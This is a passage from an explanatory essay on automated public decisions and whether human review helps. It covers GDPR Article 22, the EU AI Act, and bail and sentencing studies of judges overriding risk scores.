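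If 99 percent of the flags are right, a careful officer should reject about 1 percent, or eight of the week's 800. But if 20 percent are wrong, the officer should reject 160, and one who rejects only eight has caught at most 5 percent of the mistakes. The agency can tell which is the case only if someone investigates a sample of flags independently of the score.

Three minutes is equally ambiguous, because in that time an officer can check one database for a recent change of address but can't read a year of bank statements. The table is based on the assumption that the officer sees little beyond the score and a short summary.

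| Rule | How it classifies the case | What follows for the claimant |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably solely automated | The suspension is unlawful unless a law authorises such decisions and provides safeguards. The claimant can demand an explanation of how their data led to the result. |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11, if a police fraud unit did the same work | Probably solely automated | The decision is unlawful unless a law authorises it. That law must at least give the person a right to human intervention. |
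| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Probably solely automated | The decision can be lawful, but the agency must inform the claimant and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter conditions apply if the model uses health data. |
| UK policing rules, sections 50A to 50D | Probably solely automated | Much the same safeguards apply, but the force can withhold them in some investigations if a person reconsiders the decision. |
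| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | High-risk, because the model profiles people | The Act provides for notice that the system is in use and an explanation of its role. It gives no right to a human decision. |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Probably high-impact | The agency must follow the minimum practices. |
| Canada's directive | Covered, because the model assists the officer | The claimant is owed an explanation and information about ways to challenge the decision. |

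Only the European and British data protection rules lead to the conclusion that the decision itself is automated. That conclusion is "probable" because the officer has little information beyond the score and follows it 99 percent of the time, much like the lenders in SCHUFA. The conclusion would be weaker if the summary contained independent evidence and the officer could show how that evidence had determined the outcome of particular cases.

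If the agency instead allows ten minutes for each flag and supplies the whole file, an officer can clear only 48 a day, so the agency needs more than three officers for the same 160. The AI Act and the Canadian directive still apply, but under the GDPR and its British counterpart the decision is probably now human. The claimant then loses the special rights attached to automated decisions but can still use ordinary appeals. This makes sense if the review is good, because a person has judged the claim. But it also gives the agency a reason to overstate how thorough its reviews are, and the claimant cannot see what was on the officer's screen.

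An agency that cannot afford three officers might spend more time on some cases than on others. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examine two ways of treating cases in which a model is unsure. With *selective abstention*, the system withholds its prediction and the official decides unaided. With *selective friction*, the official sees the prediction with a warning. Both depend on a measure of uncertainty called entropy, which is zero when the model gives an outcome a probability of 0 or 100 percent and highest at 50 percent. The designer chooses the level of entropy at which the system withholds the prediction or shows the warning.

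With warnings on 20 of the 160 flags, the officer could spend ten minutes on each of those and two minutes on each of the other 140. The work would still take eight hours, an average of three minutes per flag. The claimants in the 20 uncertain cases could argue more strongly that a person had judged them. The other 140 cases would get less attention than before, and the decisions in them would be more likely to count as automated.

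Uncertain predictions are often concentrated in groups under-represented in a model's data, so people in those groups could face more slow reviews. Sargeant and colleagues conclude that withholding uncertain predictions and showing them with a warning both risk unlawful discrimination under UK law. They prefer warnings on legal grounds, but are unsure whether warnings lead to better decisions.

### A gate or a switch

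An officer who must approve every flag fits the usual picture of a human in the loop. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define a person's role by what would happen if that person did nothing. The person's involvement is *constitutive* if the process cannot produce a decision without them, and *corrective* if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override those decisions. Baum and Laux compare the constitutive role to a gate and the corrective role to a switch.

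A system that stops a payment only when an officer approves can look much the same on screen as one that stops it after ten minutes unless the officer objects. An older scale of automation places the two at neighbouring levels, but Baum and Laux consider them different in kind, because if the officer does nothing, the payment goes through in the first system and is stopped in the second. A compulsory sign-off is constitutive however routine it has become, so the officer with 160 flags is fully in the loop even if every click is automatic.

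Corrective involvement can come at different times. A supervisor may watch the system and stop a decision before it takes effect, or review past decisions and change how the system treats later ones. Someone may also set limits in advance and revise them as results come in. Only intervention before a decision takes effect can protect the person it affects.

Baum and Laux treat *human oversight* as a demanding form of the corrective role. An overseer must be systematically prepared, be in a position to monitor the system consciously and intervene, and have the task of substantially reducing its risks. They contrast the wording of Article 22, which they think a rubber stamp could satisfy, with the AI Act's requirement that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk systems. They argue that a well-prepared supervisor outside the chain may protect people better than someone who approves every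 output without judging it. A person who has to act for the process to run gets to know the cases, but can lose the critical distance needed to notice that the whole process has gone wrong.

Suppose the invented agency replaces the officer with a supervisor who investigates 20 randomly chosen flags a day, at 24 minutes each, and can halt the model. If 20 percent of all flags are wrong, the sample will contain about four mistakes on an average day, and the chance that it contains none is about 1 percent (0.8 to the power of 20). A supervisor who recognises these mistakes can stop the model for everyone, whereas the original officer rejects one or two of the 32 wrong flags each day while the model keeps running.

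The comparison depends on the supervisor being good at the job. Baum and Laux argue conceptually and do not measure how supervisors perform, and they acknowledge that staying alert while watching a process can be harder than running it. Their reading of Article 22 also focuses on its wording. The 2018 guidelines and the British statute already reject token involvement, which narrows the legal gap between a gate and a switch.

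People in either role may also find it hard to judge independently of the system. Baum and Laux contrast a judge with a hospital doctor. The judge weighs a risk score alongside separate legal reasoning and knowledge of the case, and could in principle reach the same view without the score. The doctor has worked with a warning system for years, and it has shaped their sense of which patients are in danger. They may override individual alerts and still see risk in the system's terms. A fraud officer who learned the job from a model's flags could be in the same position as the doctor, and more time per case would not fix the problem.

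Where the person in the loop is also the only plausible overseer, Baum and Laux suggest dividing the work, so that someone at the front line handles individual cases and an independent person elsewhere looks for patterns across them. The invented agency would have a legal reason to keep the officer as well as the supervisor. If it relied on the supervisor alone, 140 of the day's 160 claimants would lose their payments without anyone having looked at their cases, and in the EU it would need a law authorising those decisions, however good the supervisor was.

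## The reasons for keeping decisions with people

If a supervisor who checks samples can prevent more wrongful suspensions than an officer who approves every flag, anyone who still wants a person to judge each case has to show how this would benefit claimants. Lawyers and philosophers have offered reasons based on error, discretion, responsibility, the right to dispute a decision, and dignity. These reasons have to hold despite good evidence that people judge inconsistently and that a computer can sometimes predict better.

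### The case for machines

Two judges can treat the same defendant differently, and so can one judge on different days. Psychologists call this unwanted variation *noise*. It differs from bias, which is a tendency to err in one direction. A court with one harsh judge and one lenient judge is noisy even if its average sentence is right.

Sentences in American federal courts can vary widely between judges. Federal judges had to follow sentencing guidelines, which work like a simple algorithm, until the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, reports in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that differences between judges then rose sharply and almost doubled in some jurisdictions. In one study he cites, drawing a harsh judge could add six months to a defendant's sentence. Because judges receive their cases by chance, differences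 in the relevant facts can't explain the gap between them, though judges may also have used their new freedom to respond to such facts.

A program gives identical cases identical scores, which removes this kind of noise, but it can be consistently wrong. Bail decisions are a good test of whether a program is more accurate than a judge, because they depend largely on a prediction. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model on past New York City cases to predict what defendants would do if released. They then simulated releasing the defendants whom the model rated least risky.

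In one simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7 percent with no change in the jailing rate. In another, jailing fell by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. "Crime" in these figures mainly means failing to appear in court, because New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight. Violent crime fell too, and the simulated policy could reduce racial disparities at the same time.

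When the model would release someone whom a judge jailed, the researchers have no outcome to check. They can estimate one from released defendants with similar records, but the judge may have seen something that the records lack, such as a threat made in the courtroom. The jailed defendant would then be more dangerous than those released defendants, and the simulated gain would be too large.

Kleinberg and colleagues partly got around this problem by using the largely random assignment of cases to judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter judge releases 80 of another 100. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90 and use the model to pick the ten riskiest to jail. They know whether each of the remaining 80 missed court, so they can compare that group with the stricter judge's 80. If fewer of the model's 80 missed court, the model chose whom to jail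 better than the stricter judge did.

This comparison doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released, but it tests only which additional defendants to jail. It can't show what would happen if the model released defendants whom even lenient judges detain. Both headline figures involve some such releases, so they depend partly on estimated outcomes.

Other evidence also favours algorithms. A later study by Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20 percent of New York judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. In the experiments in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, people ranked offenders by risk about as well as standard tools when little information was available, but the tools did better when there was more.

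Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that people's bad decisions do not mean machines would decide better, and that decisions about human beings involve special emotional and moral considerations. They may be right, but anyone who prefers a judge for moral reasons has to accept that wrong predictions may harm more people, including defendants jailed because the judge predicted poorly.

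### Mistakes that repeat

The commonest reason for distrusting automated decisions is that they can go wrong for many people at once. As an argument for human decisions, it looks like this:

1. When one program decides many cases, a single flaw harms everyone it affects.
2. Officials make different mistakes from one another, so no single mistake reaches everybody.
3. Nobody can undo some harms, such as time in jail, after discovering the flaw.
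4. So where the harm is irreversible, a person should judge each case before the decision takes effect.

The Child Benefit suspensions fit this pattern, because the same gaps in travel data affected thousands of eligible families. A repeated error can also be deliberate. Since 2013, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement has used a computerised risk assessment to help decide whether to detain people awaiting immigration hearings. According to a study of AI in asylum systems by Chatham House, a British policy institute, researchers found that officials had adjusted the tool's factors and weights to suit the policy of the day. Under the first Trump administration's "no release" policy, the tool could in effect no longer recommend against detention, and this one central change altered its advice on everybody.

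The premise that officials make different mistakes is doubtful, because they share training, guidance and prejudices. A bad instruction can affect as many of an office's decisions as a bad line of code. A program's errors may also be easier to repair, because once somebody finds the flaw, a single correction fixes every later case. For this reason, Huq prefers reforming the tool to relying on the judgment of thousands of officials.

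Fixing a system centrally comes too late for people who have already gone to jail or lost their home. The CJEU took this problem seriously in 2017 when it examined a planned agreement to send airline passenger data to Canada. According to Chatham House, the court wanted someone to re-examine every automated match individually, by non-automated means, before officials acted against the passenger.

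This reply supports a check before the harm occurs, which doesn't require a human decision in every case. When HMRC began asking Child Benefit claimants for proof before suspending payments, it protected honest families mainly by changing the order of events. A judge can't delay a bail decision in the same way, because a defendant waiting in custody is already suffering the harm. The argument for a human check is therefore stronger for bail than for benefits, provided the judge catches errors the tool has missed.

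### Discretion

Many statutes give officials a choice, and a program may be unfit to make it even if it predicts well. The argument from discretion is:

1. The law requires officials to judge some cases on their own facts, including facts that no rule-maker foresaw.
2. A program can consider only the facts that its designers chose to include.
3. So a program should not take those decisions.

German law follows this reasoning. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act (*Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*), an agency can issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision allows it and the case involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An official has discretion when the law leaves the consequence open, for example when an agency "may" withdraw a licence. A margin of assessment is freedom in deciding whether an open-ended condition applies, such as whether a candidate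 is suitable for a post.

A provision published by Gesetze Bayern, Bavaria's online collection of laws, allows regional broadcasters to send fully automated notices about the broadcasting fee on the same condition. Most households owe a fixed fee, so these notices usually require little judgment.

The German test lets a program decide alone only if the decision follows from a fixed rule, no matter how accurate the program is. Parliament can still allow a discretionary decision to be automated by changing "may" to "must" in the law. The agency can then use a computer that doesn't exercise judgment, but an official can no longer help somebody whose case the rule fits badly.

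France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel (2018), gave agencies more freedom when it upheld a law that let them take individual decisions solely by algorithm. The law's challengers objected that officials would give up their power to assess each person's situation. The court reasoned that the program would apply rules and criteria that the agency had set in advance. In effect, the agency could do its assessing when it designed the system.

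The judges relied on three conditions:

- The agency must state in the decision that it used an algorithm, and must disclose the main features on request. If a protected secret prevents this, the agency can't decide by algorithm alone.
- The person must be able to appeal within the administration, and whoever hears the appeal can't rely on the algorithm alone.
- The algorithm must not use sensitive data.

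They also barred agencies from relying solely on algorithms that can revise their own rules without the agency's control and validation. The agency must be able to explain to the person, in detail and in terms they can understand, how the algorithm treated their case. An agency could still train a model on past cases, test it and then freeze it, so long as it could explain the results. The explanatory note to an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, was stricter. It gave deep learning as an example of a technique that agencies could not explain and so could not use for automatic decisions.

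Huq challenges the idea that unforeseen facts matter much. Many laws limit officials to a closed list of relevant facts, so anything else a claimant mentions is legally irrelevant. Even where the law is open-ended, officials who handle thousands of cases develop habits that work like rules. Language models also weaken the premise that a system can consider only the facts its designers foresaw, because they can read a claimant's letter and respond to a fact that nobody listed.

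One argument for keeping decisions with people is that some individuals are exceptions, and more data does not guarantee that a program will recognise them. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes judging data-driven rules by how far they take individuals into account, how uncertain they are and how much harm they can do. On this view, jailing someone calls for a much more individual assessment than sending a fee notice.

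A person can do part of an assessment and leave the rest to software. *AI and Public Administration* (Nešpor, Jareš and Klimentová, 2026) describes how Denmark values homes for tax. Software finds 10 to 15 similar properties that sold recently and adjusts their prices for differences such as size and age. Staff then review any exceptional features the software did not capture.

A prediction also doesn't determine what to do about it. *Judging facts, judging norms* points out that courts use factual predictions about reoffending to reach normative judgments about bail. If a defendant has a 30 percent chance of missing court, somebody still has to decide whether that is enough to justify jail. Huq accepts this limit and would not use machines for decisions that involve moral judgment. Language models have learned to argue fluently about moral questions since Huq wrote in 2020, but that ability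 does not give them the authority to decide how much risk a community should accept.

### Responsibility

When the state jails someone or stops their income, somebody must explain the decision, defend it and face the consequences if it was wrong. A program can't face consequences, so a person must make the decision. Nešpor and colleagues similarly connect human-led public authority to democratic legitimacy and accountability.

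Even if both premises are true, putting a person at the end of the process may not produce real responsibility. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure while having little control over it. In her comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside.

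If a family wrongly loses its income, the agency can blame the officer who reviews 160 flags a day and clicked "confirm" on this one, although managers chose the model, the threshold and the three-minute limit on each review. Having an officer sign off on a decision can therefore make accountability worse, because it draws attention away from the people who could have prevented the mistake.

One reply is to hold whoever controls the system responsible. A minister can answer to parliament for buying a faulty system, and a court can order the agency to pay compensation. Chatham House describes the underlying concern as a sense that "a human or institutional subject" should remain accountable. If an institution is enough, then on this argument someone must answer for the system, but a person need not decide every case.

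Defenders of individual judgment can respond that responsibility spread across an institution is easy to evade. A judge who orders detention in open court has to face the defendant and cannot plausibly blame a supplier. This argument holds only if the person deciding has the authority, competence and information needed for a meaningful review. A bail judge usually has all three, but the temporary staff who suspended Child Benefit lacked the information. The argument therefore supports keeping the judge's role, but gives little support to requiring a clerk to click to approve a decision.

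French experience suggests that agencies may overstate the human role in their decisions. According to a report published by Vie publique, France's public information service, court rulings and research have raised doubts about how much people contribute to decisions that officials call "partially automated".

### Reasons that people can dispute

Even a correct decision can be hard to accept if nobody will discuss the grounds for it. The argument from contestability is:

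1. The state owes people reasons when it imposes a serious burden on them.
2. People can dispute those reasons only if someone will listen and can change the result.
3. Only a person can do that properly.
4. So people should be able to get a decision from a person.

Huq discusses the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only because one conscientious person looked into the result. Her case seems to show why people need someone who will listen.

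Huq nevertheless doubts that a right to human review would improve matters overall. Many people with weak claims would also appeal, and reviewers could not always distinguish those claims from strong ones like Taylor's. Money, education and social class might affect who appeals as much as the merits of the claims do. Some people would therefore win undeservedly, and their success could take resources from someone in need.

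For example, suppose a program refuses 1,000 applications, 100 of them wrongly. Forty of the wrongly refused applicants appeal, and 30 win. Two hundred of the rightly refused applicants also appeal, and 50 win. The appeals leave 70 wrong refusals and add 50 wrong awards, so the total number of errors rises from 100 to 120.

The total depends on treating both kinds of error as equally bad. If wrongly refusing a family a home is twice as bad as wrongly awarding one, the harm falls from 200 units to 190, and the appeals were worthwhile. Huq is right to count the harm from mistaken awards, but counting errors doesn't determine how much weight each kind should get.

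Huq also argues that the state often acts without giving reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. A program does have reasons behind it, since its designers chose its goals and data deliberately. This partly answers the charge that machines act arbitrarily, but it would not have helped Taylor. She complained that the program had the wrong information about her, and good reasons for the design can't correct a false record.

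Huq would improve the system, for example by correcting the data for everyone. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions in addition to regulation of whole systems. This right would be modelled on due process, the legal guarantee of fair procedure, and would let someone in Taylor's position challenge a decision without waiting for an audit. Huq accepts that individual challenges may also alert an agency to a fault.

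None of this requires a person to make the original decision. The French ruling allows a program to decide first, as long as the agency doesn't rely on the algorithm alone when it handles an appeal. Both this ruling and the new British rules give people little protection against harm that occurs before an appeal, and they give the least to people who have to appeal while detained.

### Dignity and Huq's alternative

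The claim that machine decisions offend dignity is harder to define. In one version, the state must treat people as individuals, while a program judges each person by the record of others who resemble them. On this view, a program's decision wrongs the person even if the result is correct. This could justify a right to a human decision regardless of how accurate humans are.

Officials, like programs, generalise from past cases, often without noticing, and a program can take individual evidence into account. The premise that only programs judge people by their resemblance to others is therefore weak. Huq adds that a hearing may be humiliating, since a powerful stranger may air someone's failings in public, rush through the case or dislike them. Some people might prefer an impersonal process. Nešpor and colleagues cite research by Helberger, Araujo and de Vreese, who found that certain age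 groups considered automated decisions fairer than human ones.

The argument is stronger when a decision assigns blame for something in the past. Suppose inspectors know that nine in ten passengers on a tram have not paid, and fine one at random. They will probably be right, but they would have had the same evidence if that passenger had bought a ticket. Fines like this give passengers no reason to pay, because a ticket doesn't protect them. Huq accepts that purely statistical evidence has this defect, but considers it less important for predictions, which make up most government uses of machine learning.

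A bail decision is mainly a prediction, so the tram example is only a weak objection to the Public Safety Assessment. It is a stronger objection to a fraud score. If an agency concludes that someone lied because people like them often lie, it is blaming that person based on other people's conduct. The agency needs evidence about the claim itself, whether a person or a program weighs that evidence.

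Defenders of human decisions can set aside the point about statistics and argue that someone who understands what jail means should decide the case of a person who could be sent there. Huq suspects that this is little more than an aesthetic preference, which later generations may not share. Huq also argues that the hope of mercy cannot be the basis for a right, because nobody is entitled to mercy. That is a fair point about rights, but room for mercy in court is still valuable, and a legislature can reasonably choose to keep it.

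Huq proposes a different right, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a risk score is well calibrated if, for example, about 30 percent of the people given a 30 percent risk go on to offend. Huq's right is broader and includes fair procedure, privacy and equality. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* explains it as a claim to a good instrument rather than to a correct decision. A defendant could object to poor data or to errors that fall mainly on one racial group, but not merely because a sound tool was wrong in their case.

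The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) proposes choosing better decisions over human ones, and suggests that the public may eventually call for governments to use AI to make decisions. The proposal has advantages for people who don't know that a bad system is harming them, because one successful challenge can help all of them.

Even a perfectly calibrated tool could give its top score to many people who would not offend, as New Jersey's figures illustrate. If a judge jailed everyone with that score based on the score alone, those people would be jailed even though the tool was correctly calibrated.

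Huq doubts that scattered individuals can reduce the state's power by using a right to a human decision, but a right to a calibrated tool would in practice be even harder for one defendant to enforce, because showing that a score is badly calibrated takes data on thousands of cases. Huq expects to rely on regulation as well as lawsuits, and the proposal would probably need a regulator with access to the data.

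### What better systems would change

Some of these arguments depend on machines making mistakes, and others would apply even to a machine that made none. Most combine both kinds of reasoning.

| Argument | What weakens as systems become more accurate | What does not weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated error | The expected number of people harmed | The need to detect a flaw before it causes irreversible harm |
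| Discretion | The claim that officials predict individual behaviour better | The choice of how much risk justifies coercion |
| Responsibility | The number of wrongful decisions that someone must answer for | The need for someone with control to answer for each of them |
| Contestability | The chance that an appeal will reveal a mistake | The duty to give reasons and hear a reply |
| Dignity | Very little | The objection to facing a machine, if it is sound |

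Accuracy is also harder to establish for a bail tool than for a fraud model. An agency can check the transactions a fraud model flags, but a bail tool could recommend jail for the wrong people for years without any record of the mistake, so claims about its accuracy deserve more caution.

Better systems may make the problem of responsibility worse. An official who overrides a poor tool can point to its record of errors. Overriding a tool that is nearly always right carries more personal risk, because an official who turns out to be wrong will have to explain why they ignored it. Many will find it safer to agree, and a court will then be less able to tell from their signatures who made the decision.

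Even if a tool could perfectly predict which defendants would miss court without help, New Jersey's judges would still have to decide how much liberty to take away to prevent a missed date. They would have to choose between jail and something milder, such as a reminder or a lift to the courthouse.

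## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

A law that requires a judge or caseworker to review a score before it takes effect relies on that person to notice when the score is wrong. Reviewers can fail in three ways. They may accept a wrong output, which is what people usually mean by automation bias. They may reject a correct one, adding a mistake the software would not have made. Or they may override scores in a biased pattern, for instance by sparing white defendants more often than Black defendants with the same score. Reducing one failure can make another worse, because staff who learn to challenge the software more often will probably reject more of its correct outputs too.

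### What an override rate leaves out

An agency can easily count how often its staff reject a recommendation, but the count shows little about whether they were right to. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and three reviewers each handle the full set and reject 100. The first could catch all 100 errors, the second could catch about 10 by rejecting at random, and the third could catch none, yet all three would have the same 10% rejection rate.

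| Reviewer | Override rate | Wrong recommendations corrected | Right recommendations rejected | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Overrides at random | 10% | 10 | 90 | 180 |
| Overrides with skill | 10% | 80 | 20 | 40 |

Two of these reviewers have the same override rate, but one makes more than four times as many mistakes as the other. The reviewer who approves everything does better than the one who overrides at random.

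The table can also hide bias. If the 1,000 people belong to two groups of equal size, with 50 wrong recommendations in each, the skilled reviewer's 80 corrections might include 48 people from the first group and 32 from the second. That would leave 2 people in the first group and 18 in the second with an uncorrected mistake, but every figure in the table would stay the same.

Telling these reviewers apart requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. In bail cases, researchers have to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so their conclusions depend on how accurate those estimates are.

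### Judges who override a bail score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges saw a recommendation and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. A score of 6 for new arrest always led to a recommendation to detain.

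These judges rejected 18 percent of the tool's recommendations overall, including 54 percent of those to detain and 12 percent of those to release. They still responded to the tool, since the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detain.

A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one simply by releasing more people, so the researchers held the release rate constant. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had instead released the 80 percent with the lowest scores. Some of those people had gone to jail, so the researchers estimated how they would have behaved from the records of judges who released nearly everyone with such scores. They could do this because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random.

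The judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent, compared with following the algorithm at the same release rates. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of all the judges made overrides that were no better than chance. The 90 and 10 percent figures were unchanged when Angelova and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2025.

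The accurate and inaccurate judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records. A court that monitored only override rates could not have told the two groups apart.

The accurate judges seem to have differed from the inaccurate ones in their use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the accurate judges attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the inaccurate ones attached more to demographic factors such as race. The inaccurate judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent offence, they became more likely to detain other defendants who were low-risk.

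The setting limits how far these results generalize. Judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. The defendant appeared by video, and the prosecutor almost never attended. A contested detention hearing in New Jersey gives a judge much more information. The estimates for individual judges were also too imprecise to identify the good ones, so a court could not use this method to decide which judges to trust with overrides.

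Hiring managers show a similar weakness. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that those with high override rates made worse hires, according to Angelova and colleagues.

### The same judge with and without the score

A more direct test is to show a judge the score in some cases and withhold it in others. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly selected the cases in which the judge received scores and a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, the points table that New Jersey uses. In each case, the judge then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets a person go without paying a deposit.

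Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of these cases. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in about 76 percent of cases when the judge had seen it and in 70 percent when the judge had not. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, so the 76 percent figure is not by itself evidence of heavy reliance.

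An agency can measure how far its staff defer to a score by withholding it in randomly chosen cases. The lenders' high rate of agreement with the score in the SCHUFA case could not show how far they deferred to it.

The trial also allowed the researchers to compare the accuracy of decisions made with and without the score, even though they could not see how people given cash bail would have behaved without bail. Suppose each group contains 100 people, 70 of whom would stay out of trouble if released on a signature bond. The judge releases 60 of those 70 without the score and 55 with it, so needless bail orders rise from 10 to 15. The researchers never learn the number 70, but random assignment makes it about equal in both groups. They can count the 60 and the 55, and the difference gives the increase of five needless bail orders.

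Giving the judge the recommendation did not significantly change the judge's error rate, whether errors were measured by missed court dates, new offences or new violent offences. It also did not make the judge noticeably harsher or more lenient, and the judge ordered cash bail in about a quarter of cases with or without it.

The score never decided cases alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues had to work out how it would have done. They knew what happened when a judge released someone for whom the score recommended bail, but not what would have happened if a judge had followed a recommendation to release instead of ordering bail, so they calculated the best and worst possibilities for those cases. Even with this uncertainty, relying on the score alone would have led to needless bail more often than the judge's decisions did, especially for non-white arrestees.

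Whether that makes the judge better than the score alone depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For violent offences, the judge did better if a needless bail order was at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who went on to commit one. The result was inconclusive at a ratio of 0.1, which means accepting ten needless bail orders to prevent one violent offence. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the score alone was better.

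The two studies made different comparisons, which may explain why this result differs from that of the mid-Atlantic study, in which the algorithm beat most judges. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant and so tested how well the algorithm ranked defendants. In Dane County the researchers tested the recommendations as the court received them, and these called for cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, well above the judge's own rate. A tool can rank people well and still give advice that is too harsh if somebody has set its threshold too low. The courts, tools and judges also differed, so the threshold may not be the whole explanation.

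The Dane County figures come from interim data covering about 40 percent of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method. Some people pay cash bail and are released, so a cash bail decision does not always mean jail.

### A language model in the judge's place

Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the Dane County cases to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024. They told it to act as a judge, gave it the information that goes into the Public Safety Assessment, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail and explain its choice. The model was harsher than the human judge and made more mistakes overall, mostly by ordering cash bail for people who would have behaved if released.

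Models have improved a great deal since then, so the result is a poor guide to how a current model would perform. It also concerns a model that replaces the judge, whereas officials are more likely to use one to summarise a file or draft a decision. There may then be no recommendation to accept or reject, and so no override rate. An agency could still use the Dane County design by supplying the summary in a random half of cases and comparing the decisions.

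### Whether two heads are better than one

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies of people working with AI. On average, the pair did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, despite the hope behind human review that a person and a machine will catch each other's mistakes. Pairs showed losses on tasks that involved making a decision and gains on tasks that involved creating something. They also showed losses when the AI was better than the person and gains when it was not.

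Wilson and colleagues go further than the comparison allows when they infer that better models may lead to worse outcomes. If a caseworker is right 70 percent of the time, a program 90 percent and the two together 85 percent, the program has still improved the caseworker's decisions, though by less than it could have. The review does suggest that reviewers can reduce accuracy once a system is better than they are, as most of the mid-Atlantic judges did.

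### Rejecting a prediction on purpose

The bail studies treat an override as a mistake if it leads to more misconduct. That is reasonable where the law requires judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. But in sentencing, a judge may accept that a prediction is right and still decline to act on it.

In July 2002, Virginia introduced a statewide risk score for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences. The state wanted to keep the lowest-risk quarter out of jail or prison, and judges could see who qualified from a ticked box on the cover sheet. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people just on either side of the cut-off, who were otherwise much alike. Those who narrowly qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. The box influenced judges, but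 fewer than half of the people who qualified avoided jail or prison.

The researchers estimated the overall effect by comparing changes among eligible defendants with changes among people the scheme did not cover. Incarceration did not fall, because judges became more lenient towards low scorers and harsher towards high scorers, and the two shifts cancelled out. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

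Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Adopting the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the increase would have been 15 points. In a simulation from the version of their paper that Stevenson and Doleac published in 2024, strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

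Whether these overrides count as failures depends on what sentencing is for. The judges ignored useful information if the only aim is to incapacitate the people most likely to reoffend. But if a 19-year-old deserves less blame than a 40-year-old for the same theft, they corrected a tool that took no account of blame. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier research, including the bail simulations by Kleinberg and colleagues, mistook some choices of this kind for bad predictions. The objection has some force even for bail, since a judge may be reluctant to jail a teenager whatever the statute says.

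*Judging Risk*, a separate study of sentencing data and judges' attitudes, found that use of the tool varied greatly among Virginia judges, who were divided about it. In plea bargains, prosecutors often negotiate the sentence and the judge then approves it, so some of what looks like judicial discretion in the Virginia figures may be the prosecutor's.

### Accepting advice because it is safer

People may also follow a recommendation without believing it, because agreeing protects them from blame. In Kentucky, bail judges received recommendations based on risk scores in some cases but not in others, which Albright (2023) used as a natural experiment. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that adding the recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the predictions stayed the same. Albright found that a recommendation of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent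 in marginal cases. Since the judges had learned nothing new about the defendant's risk, the most likely explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame they would face for a mistake. This is the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone, because the official uses the software to absorb the blame.

Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders provides similar evidence. It could only recommend longer sentences, but sentences fell overall after the state introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover to be lenient. Judges told them in interviews that a judge faces worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have reoffended.

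Risk scores can also give judges cover for harsh decisions. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, found that they invoked scores selectively in pretrial hearings to justify punitive decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so public scrutiny had made the judges follow the tool more often without making them more accurate.

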